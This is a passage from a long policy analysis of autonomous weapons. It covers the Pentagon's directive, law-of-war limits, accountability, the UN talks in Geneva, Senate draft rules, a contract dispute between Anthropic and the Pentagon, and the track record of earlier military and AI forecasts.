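| An officer selects one battery of guns and the drone chooses among them | Semi-autonomous | No |
| An officer permits attacks on any artillery in the wood until six o'clock | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
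| An automatic gun at a headquarters shoots down incoming drones while a sergeant watches | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | No, because it defends a site with people in it |

Like the officer's order about the wood, Petraeus and Flanagan's order to strike armoured vehicles in a corridor names a type of target. The Pentagon could field a weapon that carries out such an order, but only after a review.

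The directive does not require a human in the loop. The phrase appears nowhere in it, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a Pentagon official said the directive does not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It does require that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which an officer can do by setting limits before launch. Hauschild writes that most governments, including those of the US and Britain, have ruled that humans must be involved at some level in the kill chain, but this is true of the US only in that loose sense.

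The directive never defines "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of human judgment depends on the circumstances. This is reasonable, since a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a drone above a market. But the vagueness makes it very hard for an outsider to show that the Pentagon has broken its own rule.

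Before formal development, an autonomous weapon must pass a senior review by the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, together with the under secretary for acquisition. In this second review, the three officials must verify that testing allowed for an enemy who tries to defeat the weapon, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that it will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended.

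A weapon that can't keep to those limits must break off or ask an operator before continuing. An American drone that needed human confirmation near a school but had lost its link would therefore have to break off, which settles a question Petraeus and Flanagan left open. But the directive sets no maximum error rate and requires only that the risk of hitting the wrong target fall to "acceptable levels".

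The exemptions from the review cover semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles, whether crewed or unmanned, and non-lethal devices used against equipment, such as jammers. The exempt defensive weapons may select only equipment as targets, so an automatic gun that selected people would still need the review. The rules are therefore least strict for air defence, Petraeus's favourite example.

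The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", though the testing requirements and the standard of human judgement still apply. It would be easy to find such a need in a major war, so the review is most likely to delay a weapon when the United States is at peace.

Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. It told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Just Security found no reports that US forces had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no direct statement that they had not. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants transparent reviews and limits on waivers. It also points out that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones for years.

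The 2023 text was still in force on 5 June 2026, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 version is the latest whose wording is certain.

### When software picks the target

The directive's definition depends on what people do, but officials tend to apply it to objects such as drones and missiles. Bondar and Mande argue in their CSIS paper that this approach leaves out the command software that directs those weapons.

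Suppose a brigade's command network detects a howitzer in drone video, selects it for attack and sends the coordinates to a launcher, which fires an ordinary guided missile. Nobody approves the target. The missile would fly the same way if a sergeant had typed in the coordinates.

The missile alone can't select a target, so it isn't autonomous. It isn't being used as a semi-autonomous weapon either, because the directive requires a person to select the target for those. The software does select the target, but the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and an office could easily classify a program that reads maps and sends messages as command software. On that reading, no review is required even though a machine chose the target.

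Under the other reading, the software, the launcher and the missile are one weapon system. Once activated, it selects and engages targets without an operator, so the directive applies in full. This reading is better because it follows the words of the definition. The exemption for defensive weapons also mentions "networked defense", in which the weapon is located away from the base it protects, so the drafters evidently knew that a network could connect the parts of a weapon.

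But that reading has no effect until somebody adopts it. An office could buy the network as an aid for officers who approve every target, and a later update could remove the approval step. The directive requires a new review when somebody makes an existing weapon autonomous, but an office that never thought of its software as part of a weapon might not ask for that review.

Bondar and Mande would settle the matter by extending the definition to any "agent", in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would cover the network in the example. They also write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader. It would include an AI program that drafts a target list, even if a colonel approves every entry. Sending every such program to three of the Pentagon's most senior officials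 would overwhelm the review, so only the narrower version is worth adopting.

### Limits set at noon for an attack at four

The directive requires everyone who uses these weapons to obey the law of war. The main rules on attacks are in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't joined it but accepts its core principles as binding custom.

Distinction means attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

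Suppose that at noon, while the farmhouse beside a wood is empty, an officer permits attacks on any artillery in the wood until six. At four, a family comes back to the farmhouse for its belongings just as the drone finds a howitzer. The software may correctly identify the howitzer, which satisfies distinction, but a strike that was proportionate at noon may not be proportionate now. The gun's military value can also change, since destroying a howitzer that is shelling a town justifies more risk to civilians than destroying one that ran out of ammunition an hour ago. A person watching could call off the attack, but a drone out of contact would have to detect the family and factor its presence into the decision to fire.

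Supporters of preset limits can reply that the law has never required a final check of the target just before impact. A cruise missile that flies 1,000 kilometres at 800 kilometres an hour is in the air for 75 minutes, and a family can come home in that time too. Commanders are legally judged on what was feasible and what they knew. A commander who keeps the area small, the time short and the targets easy to distinguish from anything civilian can therefore make one judgement that covers the whole attack.

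The weakness in this reply is that the people who planned the cruise missile strike examined that building, whereas the officer at noon has never seen the gun the drone will find, or what stands next to it. This difference matters more than the number of hours. Preset limits can probably satisfy the law against tanks in an empty desert, where a commander knows nearly everything relevant in advance, but six hours is too long over farmland that people still use.

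The duty to take feasible precautions also weakens the argument from speed. If the communications link works and an officer is free to check the target, a check is feasible, and an army that skips it to save five minutes may be breaking the law. This applies most clearly to fixed targets like the school in Minab.

People still disagree about whether existing law is enough. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, call the framework "contested and incomplete" and recommend human control, limits built into the design, and oversight throughout a weapon's life.

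### Who answers for a wrong strike

In June 2026 Baroness Helic, a Conservative peer, told the House of Lords that existing law assumes human beings will exercise judgement and restraint. She asked who is accountable when an autonomous weapon fails and kills civilians, Langford reported in the UK Defence Journal.

War crimes generally require intent, or at least recklessness. An autonomous drone might destroy a tractor and kill the driver even though its recognition software passed its tests, senior officials approved the weapon, and the officer using it set sensible limits. A court might not convict the programmers, the officials or the officer, because none of them meant to kill a farmer.

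The best reply is that the commander who sends a weapon is responsible for it, just as an artillery officer is responsible for shells that miss their target. The state also owes compensation for unlawful harm even if no individual is guilty. This reply works well if the commander understood the weapon and the drone kept records, so that investigators can tell a reasonable order from a careless one.

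Holding an individual responsible for a strike works less well when there are many strikes. A commander who approves a thousand strikes by a weapon with a 1% error rate knows that about ten will hit the wrong thing, but can't know which. Responsibility therefore moves from the person who saw the target to the people who accepted the error rate. Investigators can find those people, but they are senior, acted months earlier, and are hard to prosecute.

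In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger platoon leader, gives an example of the older kind of responsibility. During a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all agreed, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two of his own Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

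Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in what he was hearing, but that it should not make such decisions in close ground combat, where people have to infer intent from very little information. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. In his story, an experienced leader with excellent information still got it wrong, so it is a stronger argument for holding humans accountable than for relying on their accuracy.

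### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The UN had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026.

Hauschild reported that 128 countries agreed on 5 September 2026 to a non-binding text that could lead to a treaty, and named the US, Britain, Russia and China among the signatories. "Signatories" is probably the wrong word. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) gives 128 as the number of states in the convention, which works by consensus, so the figure most likely means that no member blocked the text.

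The text sets out what a future agreement might contain but does not commit anyone to adopting one. Drafts from 2024 described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can select and engage a target without a human user intervening. They called for human judgement and control suited to the context, and for limits on targets, time and area. If a final agreement keeps that description, it would apply more clearly than the Pentagon's directive does to a command network that fires an ordinary missile.

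The convention's members met again from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text, which Travers's *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (2026) had described as a possible basis for a future instrument. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a statement by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for such a treaty. But the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), and their opposition was enough to block it because the convention decides by consensus. The experts will keep drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

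Supporters want rules before the weapons spread. Helic told the Lords that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, are cheap, easy to produce in quantity and hard to contain. The main practical objection is that nobody could verify a ban. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, though its operators reportedly still make the final decision to attack. An inspector looking at an Altius couldn't tell whether an army lets it attack without human approval, and couldn't rule out a later change of software. This objection is strong against a ban on the machines but weaker against rules that require time limits and records, which investigators could check after a suspicious strike.

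A treaty would probably come too late to affect the forecast. The convention's protocols on blinding lasers and on explosive remnants of war each took about three years from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, a new protocol adopted in 2029 would enter into force in 2032, and it would bind only the countries that joined.

### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the draft would put much of the directive into law while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons. It largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill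 would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the draft also draws on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly to keep people in charge of lethal force.

The draft is more specific than the directive about what human judgement requires. Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system must record which targets it selected and why. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft forbids letting AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but it doesn't include a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

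The supervision requirement could be the most restrictive part of the Senate draft. The directive allows an autonomous weapon that nobody can reach after launch. Read strictly, the Senate draft would prohibit one, because an operator can't supervise or stop a drone whose link the enemy has jammed. That would rule out the drones that Petraeus and Flanagan consider most useful. The committee probably doesn't intend this, given its enthusiasm for the weapons, and a timer that makes the drone abort its mission might be enough to comply.

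The draft also covers military AI other than weapons, so it might apply to command software that the directive omits. But its effect would depend heavily on testing, and the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut the testing office's budget by two-thirds. The committee draft has no legal force unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

AI companies have tried to set their own limits through their contracts. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to allow "any lawful use" of its model Claude. The dispute became public in February 2026 and concerned mass surveillance as well as fully autonomous weapons. In June, The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* still described it as ongoing.

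Trump's June memorandum strengthened the Pentagon's position. It orders agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

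The government has a serious case, because a company that can switch off software during a battle could get soldiers killed, and voters didn't elect its managers to decide how the country fights. For similar reasons, Bondar and Mande argue that the military should own its command software so that it doesn't depend on a chief executive's decisions.

The company also has a good case. Its engineers know better than a buyer where the model fails, and "any lawful use" is a weak limit when American policy lets the Pentagon approve weapons that choose their own targets. A contractual limit is also much less dangerous than a remote off switch, because the buyer knows about it in advance and can choose another supplier. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum's treatment of constitutional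 rights as only "lip service".

Contract limits could matter more for AI staff officers and command networks, which use large language models, than for drones. A small drone recognises a tank with a compact vision program on board and doesn't need a language model. Even for staff and command systems, the memorandum directs the Pentagon to bring in models from several suppliers, so one company's refusal would mostly change who gets the contract.

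### What the rules would stop

The two reviews under current rules would delay American weapons that choose their own targets, but the rules wouldn't block them. They wouldn't delay Russia's. The claim about single weapons comes true if even one army succeeds, so the rules are a minor obstacle to it.

The directive is even less of an obstacle to the claim about groups of machines. It doesn't cover unarmed drones, so thirty reconnaissance drones could divide up a search without senior review. Armed drones that divide up targets a person has selected are semi-autonomous and also exempt from that review. Testers still have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which could take time with a large group.

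The rules would mostly shape what an armed swarm may do. Just Security describes a swarm sent to attack a specific tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one, because the tanks may no longer be the group the officer selected. A cautious army would recall the swarm and lose much of the advantage of having one.

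None of these rules prevents the use of AI staff officers. An agent that drafts plans for people to approve isn't a weapon under the directive, and the White House wants more such agents.

The rules could delay the command network more than any other part of the forecast, at least in the United States. The Pentagon has promised that Agent Network won't select or strike targets by itself, but it can change that policy. If officials treat such a network as a weapon, it would need both reviews before it could attack targets on the ground, and lawyers would have to accept limits set in advance for places where civilians live. If they treat it as ordinary software, only the law of war and the Pentagon's own caution would limit its use.

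## How earlier forecasts of military robots and AI turned out

In 2000, Congress tried to speed up the adoption of military robots by setting the armed forces two deadlines for making part of their aircraft and vehicles unmanned. They missed both. By contrast, most people have recently underestimated what AI would be able to do. Petraeus's forecast depends both on what the software can do and on how quickly armies adopt it, so neither record alone is enough to judge whether 2030 is too early.

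### One third unmanned by 2010 and 2015

In the defence act for fiscal 2001, *Public Law 106-398*, the U.S. Congress made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" that a third of the aircraft for deep strikes, meaning attacks far inside defended enemy territory, be unmanned by 2010. The goal for 2015 was that "one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned".

These goals were more modest than what Petraeus now expects. Remotely controlled machines counted, so no aircraft or vehicle had to make its own decisions. The deep-strike fleet was also small. The act defined it as the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft planned for 2010, plus at least 30 unmanned aircraft that could get through working air defences. With 60 crewed aircraft, 30 unmanned ones would make up a third of the fleet, so a few dozen would have been about enough to meet the goal.

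By 2010 the United States had none of them in service. The main candidate had been J-UCAS, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for the Air Force and Navy. According to *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007), the plan was for an aircraft with a radius of about 2,400 kilometres and a payload of about two tonnes. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2006. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2006) gives two of the Navy's reasons. Planners might have overstated the savings by up to a factor of three, and the Navy doubted that an unmanned aircraft could fly by itself and change its plan in the air. StrategyPage also suspected the influence of a "TacAir Mafia" of people loyal to crewed tactical aircraft. These people had a motive to oppose J-UCAS, but the two official reasons would have been enough to end most programmes.

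The Pentagon had a more modest goal than Congress. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, described the Pentagon's plan as developing and field-testing an unmanned combat aircraft by the end of the decade. A successful test in 2010 would have fulfilled that plan without producing the fleet Congress wanted.

The technical doubts turned out to be exaggerated. *UAVs (Follow Up)* warned that landing an unmanned 20,000-pound jet on an aircraft carrier would frighten even the hardiest deck crew. The Navy did it in July 2013 with the X-47B, a jet that flew itself. But the Navy was less ready to adopt the aircraft than Congress had expected, and never put it into service.

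The ground goal depended on one programme, the Army's Future Combat System, which was supposed to produce a family of new vehicles. The act, as written, called for robots to make up a third of the vehicles bought through that programme, so once the Pentagon terminated it, there was no fleet to which the goal could apply. In 2010 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the defence secretary had proposed cancelling or cutting weapon programmes worth at least $126 billion the year before. It treated the restructuring of the Future Combat System as the most significant result.

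Even by a more generous count, the Army was far from the target. Heidi Shyu, its acquisition chief, called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. Robots had become useful for narrower jobs such as disarming roadside bombs.

But the Army was also failing to deliver crewed vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) “Spin-Outs” and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* describes the Army's next plan, a new Ground Combat Vehicle by 2017. The Army cancelled this crewed vehicle in 2014. The missed 2015 goal is therefore evidence about American weapons programmes at least as much as about robots.

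### Forecasts by generals and presidents

Milley and Schmidt (2024) wrote in *America Isn’t Ready for the Wars of the Future* that "forecasts are easier to make today". Mark Milley was the top US military officer until 2023, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, invests in defence technology. They expected the next major conflict to bring AI into every aspect of military planning and execution, and they expected ground robots to lead the first phase of any future war.

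The war with Iran partly tests both forecasts. American forces used AI to recommend targets and summarise transport movements. That covers a good deal of planning and execution but falls well short of "every aspect". The campaign opened with aircraft and missiles, and ground robots did not lead it. Because the forecast about robots had no date, one can say only that it hasn't come true yet.

Milley made a more precise forecast at an event in 2024. He guessed that in ten to fifteen years, "maybe 25% to a third of the U.S. military will be robotic", according to Ceder in *One-Third of the Military Could Be Robotic by 2039*. It is too early to judge this forecast, since that period runs from 2034 to 2039. Congress wrote a similar forecast into law 24 years earlier, in 2000. It also gave a figure of one third in ten to fifteen years, but covered only part of the military.

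Whether Milley's forecast comes true depends on how the robotic share of the military is measured. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty. If each robot counts the same as a soldier, about 430,000 robots alongside them would make up a quarter of the military, and 650,000 would make up a third. The Army alone hopes to buy millions of drones within a few years, so Milley could be right long before 2034. If the measure is the share of combat units or the budget, he could easily be wrong in 2039.

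The US Army wants to bring more autonomy to at least six areas of the force and has set a nearer deadline, fiscal 2028, for some of the systems, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Warns Militaries Cannot Wait Five Years to Adapt to Drone Warfare* (2026).

| Forecast or target | Made | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned (Congress) | 2000 | 2010 | Missed |
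| A third of ground combat vehicles unmanned (Congress) | 2000 | 2015 | Missed |
| Thousands of cheap autonomous systems (Replicator) | 2023 | August 2025 | Missed, with hundreds delivered |
| AI in every aspect of the next major conflict (Milley and Schmidt) | 2024 | Next major conflict | Partly right in Iran |
| A quarter to a third of the US military robotic (Milley) | 2024 | 2034–2039 | Open |
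| AI could lead decisions on the battlefield (Zelenskyy) | By 2026 | As early as 2027 | Open |
| Autonomy in selected US Army systems | By 2026 | Fiscal 2028 | Open |

The American targets in the table whose outcomes are known were all too optimistic. People close to the fighting in Ukraine have sometimes expected too little. The planner of the all-drone assault near Kharkiv did not expect it to work. Petraeus said "No" when MacAlpine asked him in 2025 whether he could ever have imagined the war looking as it did.

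### Petraeus's own record

Petraeus has described the same future for at least two years. In October 2024 he spoke of the "enormous advent" of unmanned systems in Ukraine, and the Ukrainian World Congress's *General Petraeus* (2024) summarised his view that the role of humans in war is changing.

Petraeus was much more specific in July 2025, according to the transcript in Aspen Security Forum's *Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era* (2025). He said drones would be "algorithmically piloted" and the human in the loop would become a human on the loop. By this he meant someone who sets the criteria a machine has to meet, which is looser than the usual meaning. He already had the idea of command by preset limits that he and Flanagan later developed. A few minutes later he went further, saying the human "may or may not even be on the loop all that much".

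Petraeus predicted this but was not happy about it. In the interview that autumn, he told MacAlpine that there were "very legitimate concerns" about machines using force without a human in the loop, but said, "That's where it's headed." Asked whether this frightened him, he said, "Of course it does", and added that a CIA director learns to deal with the world as it is. In *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it*, Petraeus and Flanagan (2026) described autonomous warfare as "already emerging" in eastern Ukraine.

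Petraeus has consistently predicted the same trend, but in these statements he rarely said when it would happen. In Aspen he said machines would be fighting each other "in the not too distant future". A forecast without a date can't be shown wrong, so his consistency earns him less credit than a record of dated predictions would.

Two of his predictions have dates. TechSpot reported in October 2026 that he expected increasing use of autonomous unmanned systems in Ukraine by the end of the year. Reports up to early December support this prediction. AI guidance spread to larger Ukrainian drones during 2026, Russia began testing drones that pick their own target at the end of the flight, and a Ukrainian battalion started using software that flies several cargo drones at once. In August, Ukraine also gave Britain access to its Avengers AI Lab, a huge store of training data for such systems, according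 to Hauschild.

This prediction was easy to get right because use was already growing when TechSpot reported it, and any further growth would count as an increase. A harder prediction would have been that the thousands of autonomous drones Petraeus and Flanagan estimated in March would become tens of thousands by December. Neither army publishes the figures needed to check this.

His other dated prediction concerned AI in general. In Aspen he said that language models would "reportedly" reach the level of a Nobel laureate within two years, that is, by July 2027. He was repeating what he had heard from others, and he asked the Google executive beside him whether he agreed. For mathematics, at least, the prediction was a little too cautious, though the people around him probably thought it bold. Language models reached that level in September 2026 with a solution to one of the Millennium Prize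 problems, which are among the most famous in the field.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18.

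| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd himself) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd himself) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
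| Solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do and, to a lesser degree, how much people would use it. Their forecasts of its effect on the wider economy were about right, since most people expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

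AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) appears to reach the opposite verdict. It tracks twelve of the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Five had been settled by August 2026, and only one of those had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

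The two tallies are compatible. The Ledger collects bold claims, which are more likely to go too far, while Todd scored mainly numerical forecasts by panels of people. The tallies also share a pattern. The Ledger's one correct prediction was about a test that a computer could take, and three of its four misses required hospitals or companies to change how they worked. Five cases are very few, but Petraeus's promise of AI staff officers closely resembles the prediction that agents would join the workforce, which failed even though the software existed in 2025.

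### Why armies lag and AI surprises

Only one laboratory has to succeed for a new capability to exist. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 30% chance of solving a problem this year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A forecaster who looks at only one of them will expect failure and will usually be wrong about the field.

Adopting a weapon requires every step to work. It needs money, a factory, a test, trained crews and a commander who trusts it. If each has an independent 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all five will be is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Each step looks likely, so the forecaster feels confident about the whole. Congress made this mistake in 2000, when the machine was easier to picture than the people and organisations around it. According to Small Wars Journal, former defence secretary Robert Gates later observed that the biggest challenge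 with unmanned systems was manning them.

Progress in AI also tends to come in multiples, which people find hard to imagine. An army's training schools, by comparison, don't double their output every few months. Todd admits he didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. Early steps look trivial, and then the score seems to jump.

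Adoption also depends on whether armies and governments want the change. Milley and Schmidt write that a Turkish-made drone in Libya in 2020 may have made the first attack without human input. If it did, an army could have had a weapon that chose its own targets six years ago, but no army is yet known to use one routinely. The wait for better software can't explain a gap that long. Remote control worked well enough, and governments were wary of autonomous weapons.

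These arguments apply more to some of Petraeus's four claims than to others. AI staff work is the closest to what Todd scored, because it consists of long tasks on a computer, and a headquarters can adopt software far faster than it can adopt a fleet of vehicles. Revenue and office use grew faster than forecasters expected, and so did the number of people using Maven. A forecast of slow progress in staff work would therefore go against most of the recent record. Armed drones and groups of drones also need factories and trained units. The command network also requires a government to agree to stop approving each strike.

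The tests for the four claims are also much easier to meet than Congress's target of a third of a fleet, because only one army has to meet each test. If Russia and Ukraine each had the 33% chance from the example above, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 55%. The real increase is smaller, because the two armies copy each other's methods and face many of the same obstacles. But it is still a strong reason not to judge Petraeus's forecast directly by Congress's failure.

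### Bolder and more cautious forecasters

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, predicts a much larger role for AI than Petraeus does. In *Humanity's Last Order*, published in Small Wars Journal in August 2026, he writes that in wars beyond 2030 AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the decisive early battles. He thinks any country that keeps humans in the loop, or even on it, will lose.

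His argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does every mental task at least as well as people. He cites Google DeepMind's chief executive, who expects it in 2029 or 2030, and other company leaders who expect it sooner. Doubling the longest of these waits gives 2035. He argues that AGI would improve itself within days or minutes and then direct thousands of drone swarms at once. In his example, a swarm of 10,000 drones loses 1,000 on the first of its ten targets, and software reassigns some of the remaining 9,000 before a person could have read the report. Before the war began, officers would put all their judgement into a statement of the commander's intent, perhaps tens of thousands of pages long.

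This is an extreme version of Petraeus and Flanagan's command by preset limits, and it makes their difficulty worse. A rule about schools within 500 metres already needs great care, so an order of tens of thousands of pages will contain contradictions that nobody has noticed. Lacey would have AI test the order beforehand in thousands of simulations, which would find some of the contradictions.

Lacey makes his forecast hard to disprove. He first writes that it requires AGI, then that a delay of decades would make little difference, because a version specialised in war is inevitable and "may arrive before Christmas". The company leaders' dates are more credible than they sound, since Todd found that such people have recently been only a little too optimistic, but those dates are for when a capability will exist, not when armies will use it. Lacey answers those who expect bottlenecks by saying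 that American industry could build hundreds of millions of drones in wartime. That addresses manufacturing but not training, testing or political consent. He does leave the decision to start a war to humans, and he warns that the systems may prove brittle when they meet something new.

Sceptics of swarms expect much less. According to Hauschild, CSIS wrote in 2025 that real swarms would require "substantial advancements" in AI algorithms, communication protocols and real-time decision-making. The point about algorithms is probably out of date, since AI has beaten most forecasts made that year. Communications under jamming have no such record of surprising progress, so the point about protocols still deserves weight. Hauschild also writes that large swarms are thought to be "some time" away.

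Petraeus is closer to these sceptics than the headline about him suggests. He forecast only "the beginning" of networks of autonomous systems by 2030, and a sceptic who expects large swarms in the mid-2030s could agree. The sceptic would dispute his warning that whoever gets swarms first will leap ahead, because early deployments are usually too small to give anyone such a lead.

No expert survey or forecasting question seems to cover any of Petraeus's four claims. The forecasts that Todd scored concern mathematics, programming, revenue and office work. A panel could answer questions about weapons just as well if somebody wrote them with a clear test and a deadline. Until then, the public numbers come from individuals such as Milley, who said he was guessing.

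### How much a few cases can prove

All three settled official targets in the table of military forecasts failed. Even if half of all such targets succeeded, three in a row would fail one time in eight. The two goals from 2000 are hardly separate cases, because they came from the same section of the same act. If they count as one, there are only two independent failures, which would happen one time in four. These cases are too few to establish a success rate, and the true rate could be quite high.

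They also include a goal that Congress set to push the armed forces, not to predict what they would do. A legislator might consider an impossible deadline worthwhile if it produced some robots sooner. All three targets were American, and none came from an army fighting for its country's survival. Ukraine and Russia have changed their equipment in months, so their record would be a better guide to the claims about weapons if anyone had collected their officials' forecasts systematically.

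People also remember the forecasts that make a good story. Lacey compares his critics to the officers who mocked Jan Bloch, a writer who foresaw the trench warfare of the First World War before 1900. Bloch is famous because he was right. Dozens of others may have described future wars in equal detail, been wrong and been forgotten. A list of failed robot programmes is also selective, because targets that the Pentagon met get little press coverage.

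The American cases support the narrower expectation that a peacetime target will probably slip if it requires a large share of a force to change. The Army's target for fiscal 2028 will add another case by 30 September 2028, more than two years before the end of 2030.
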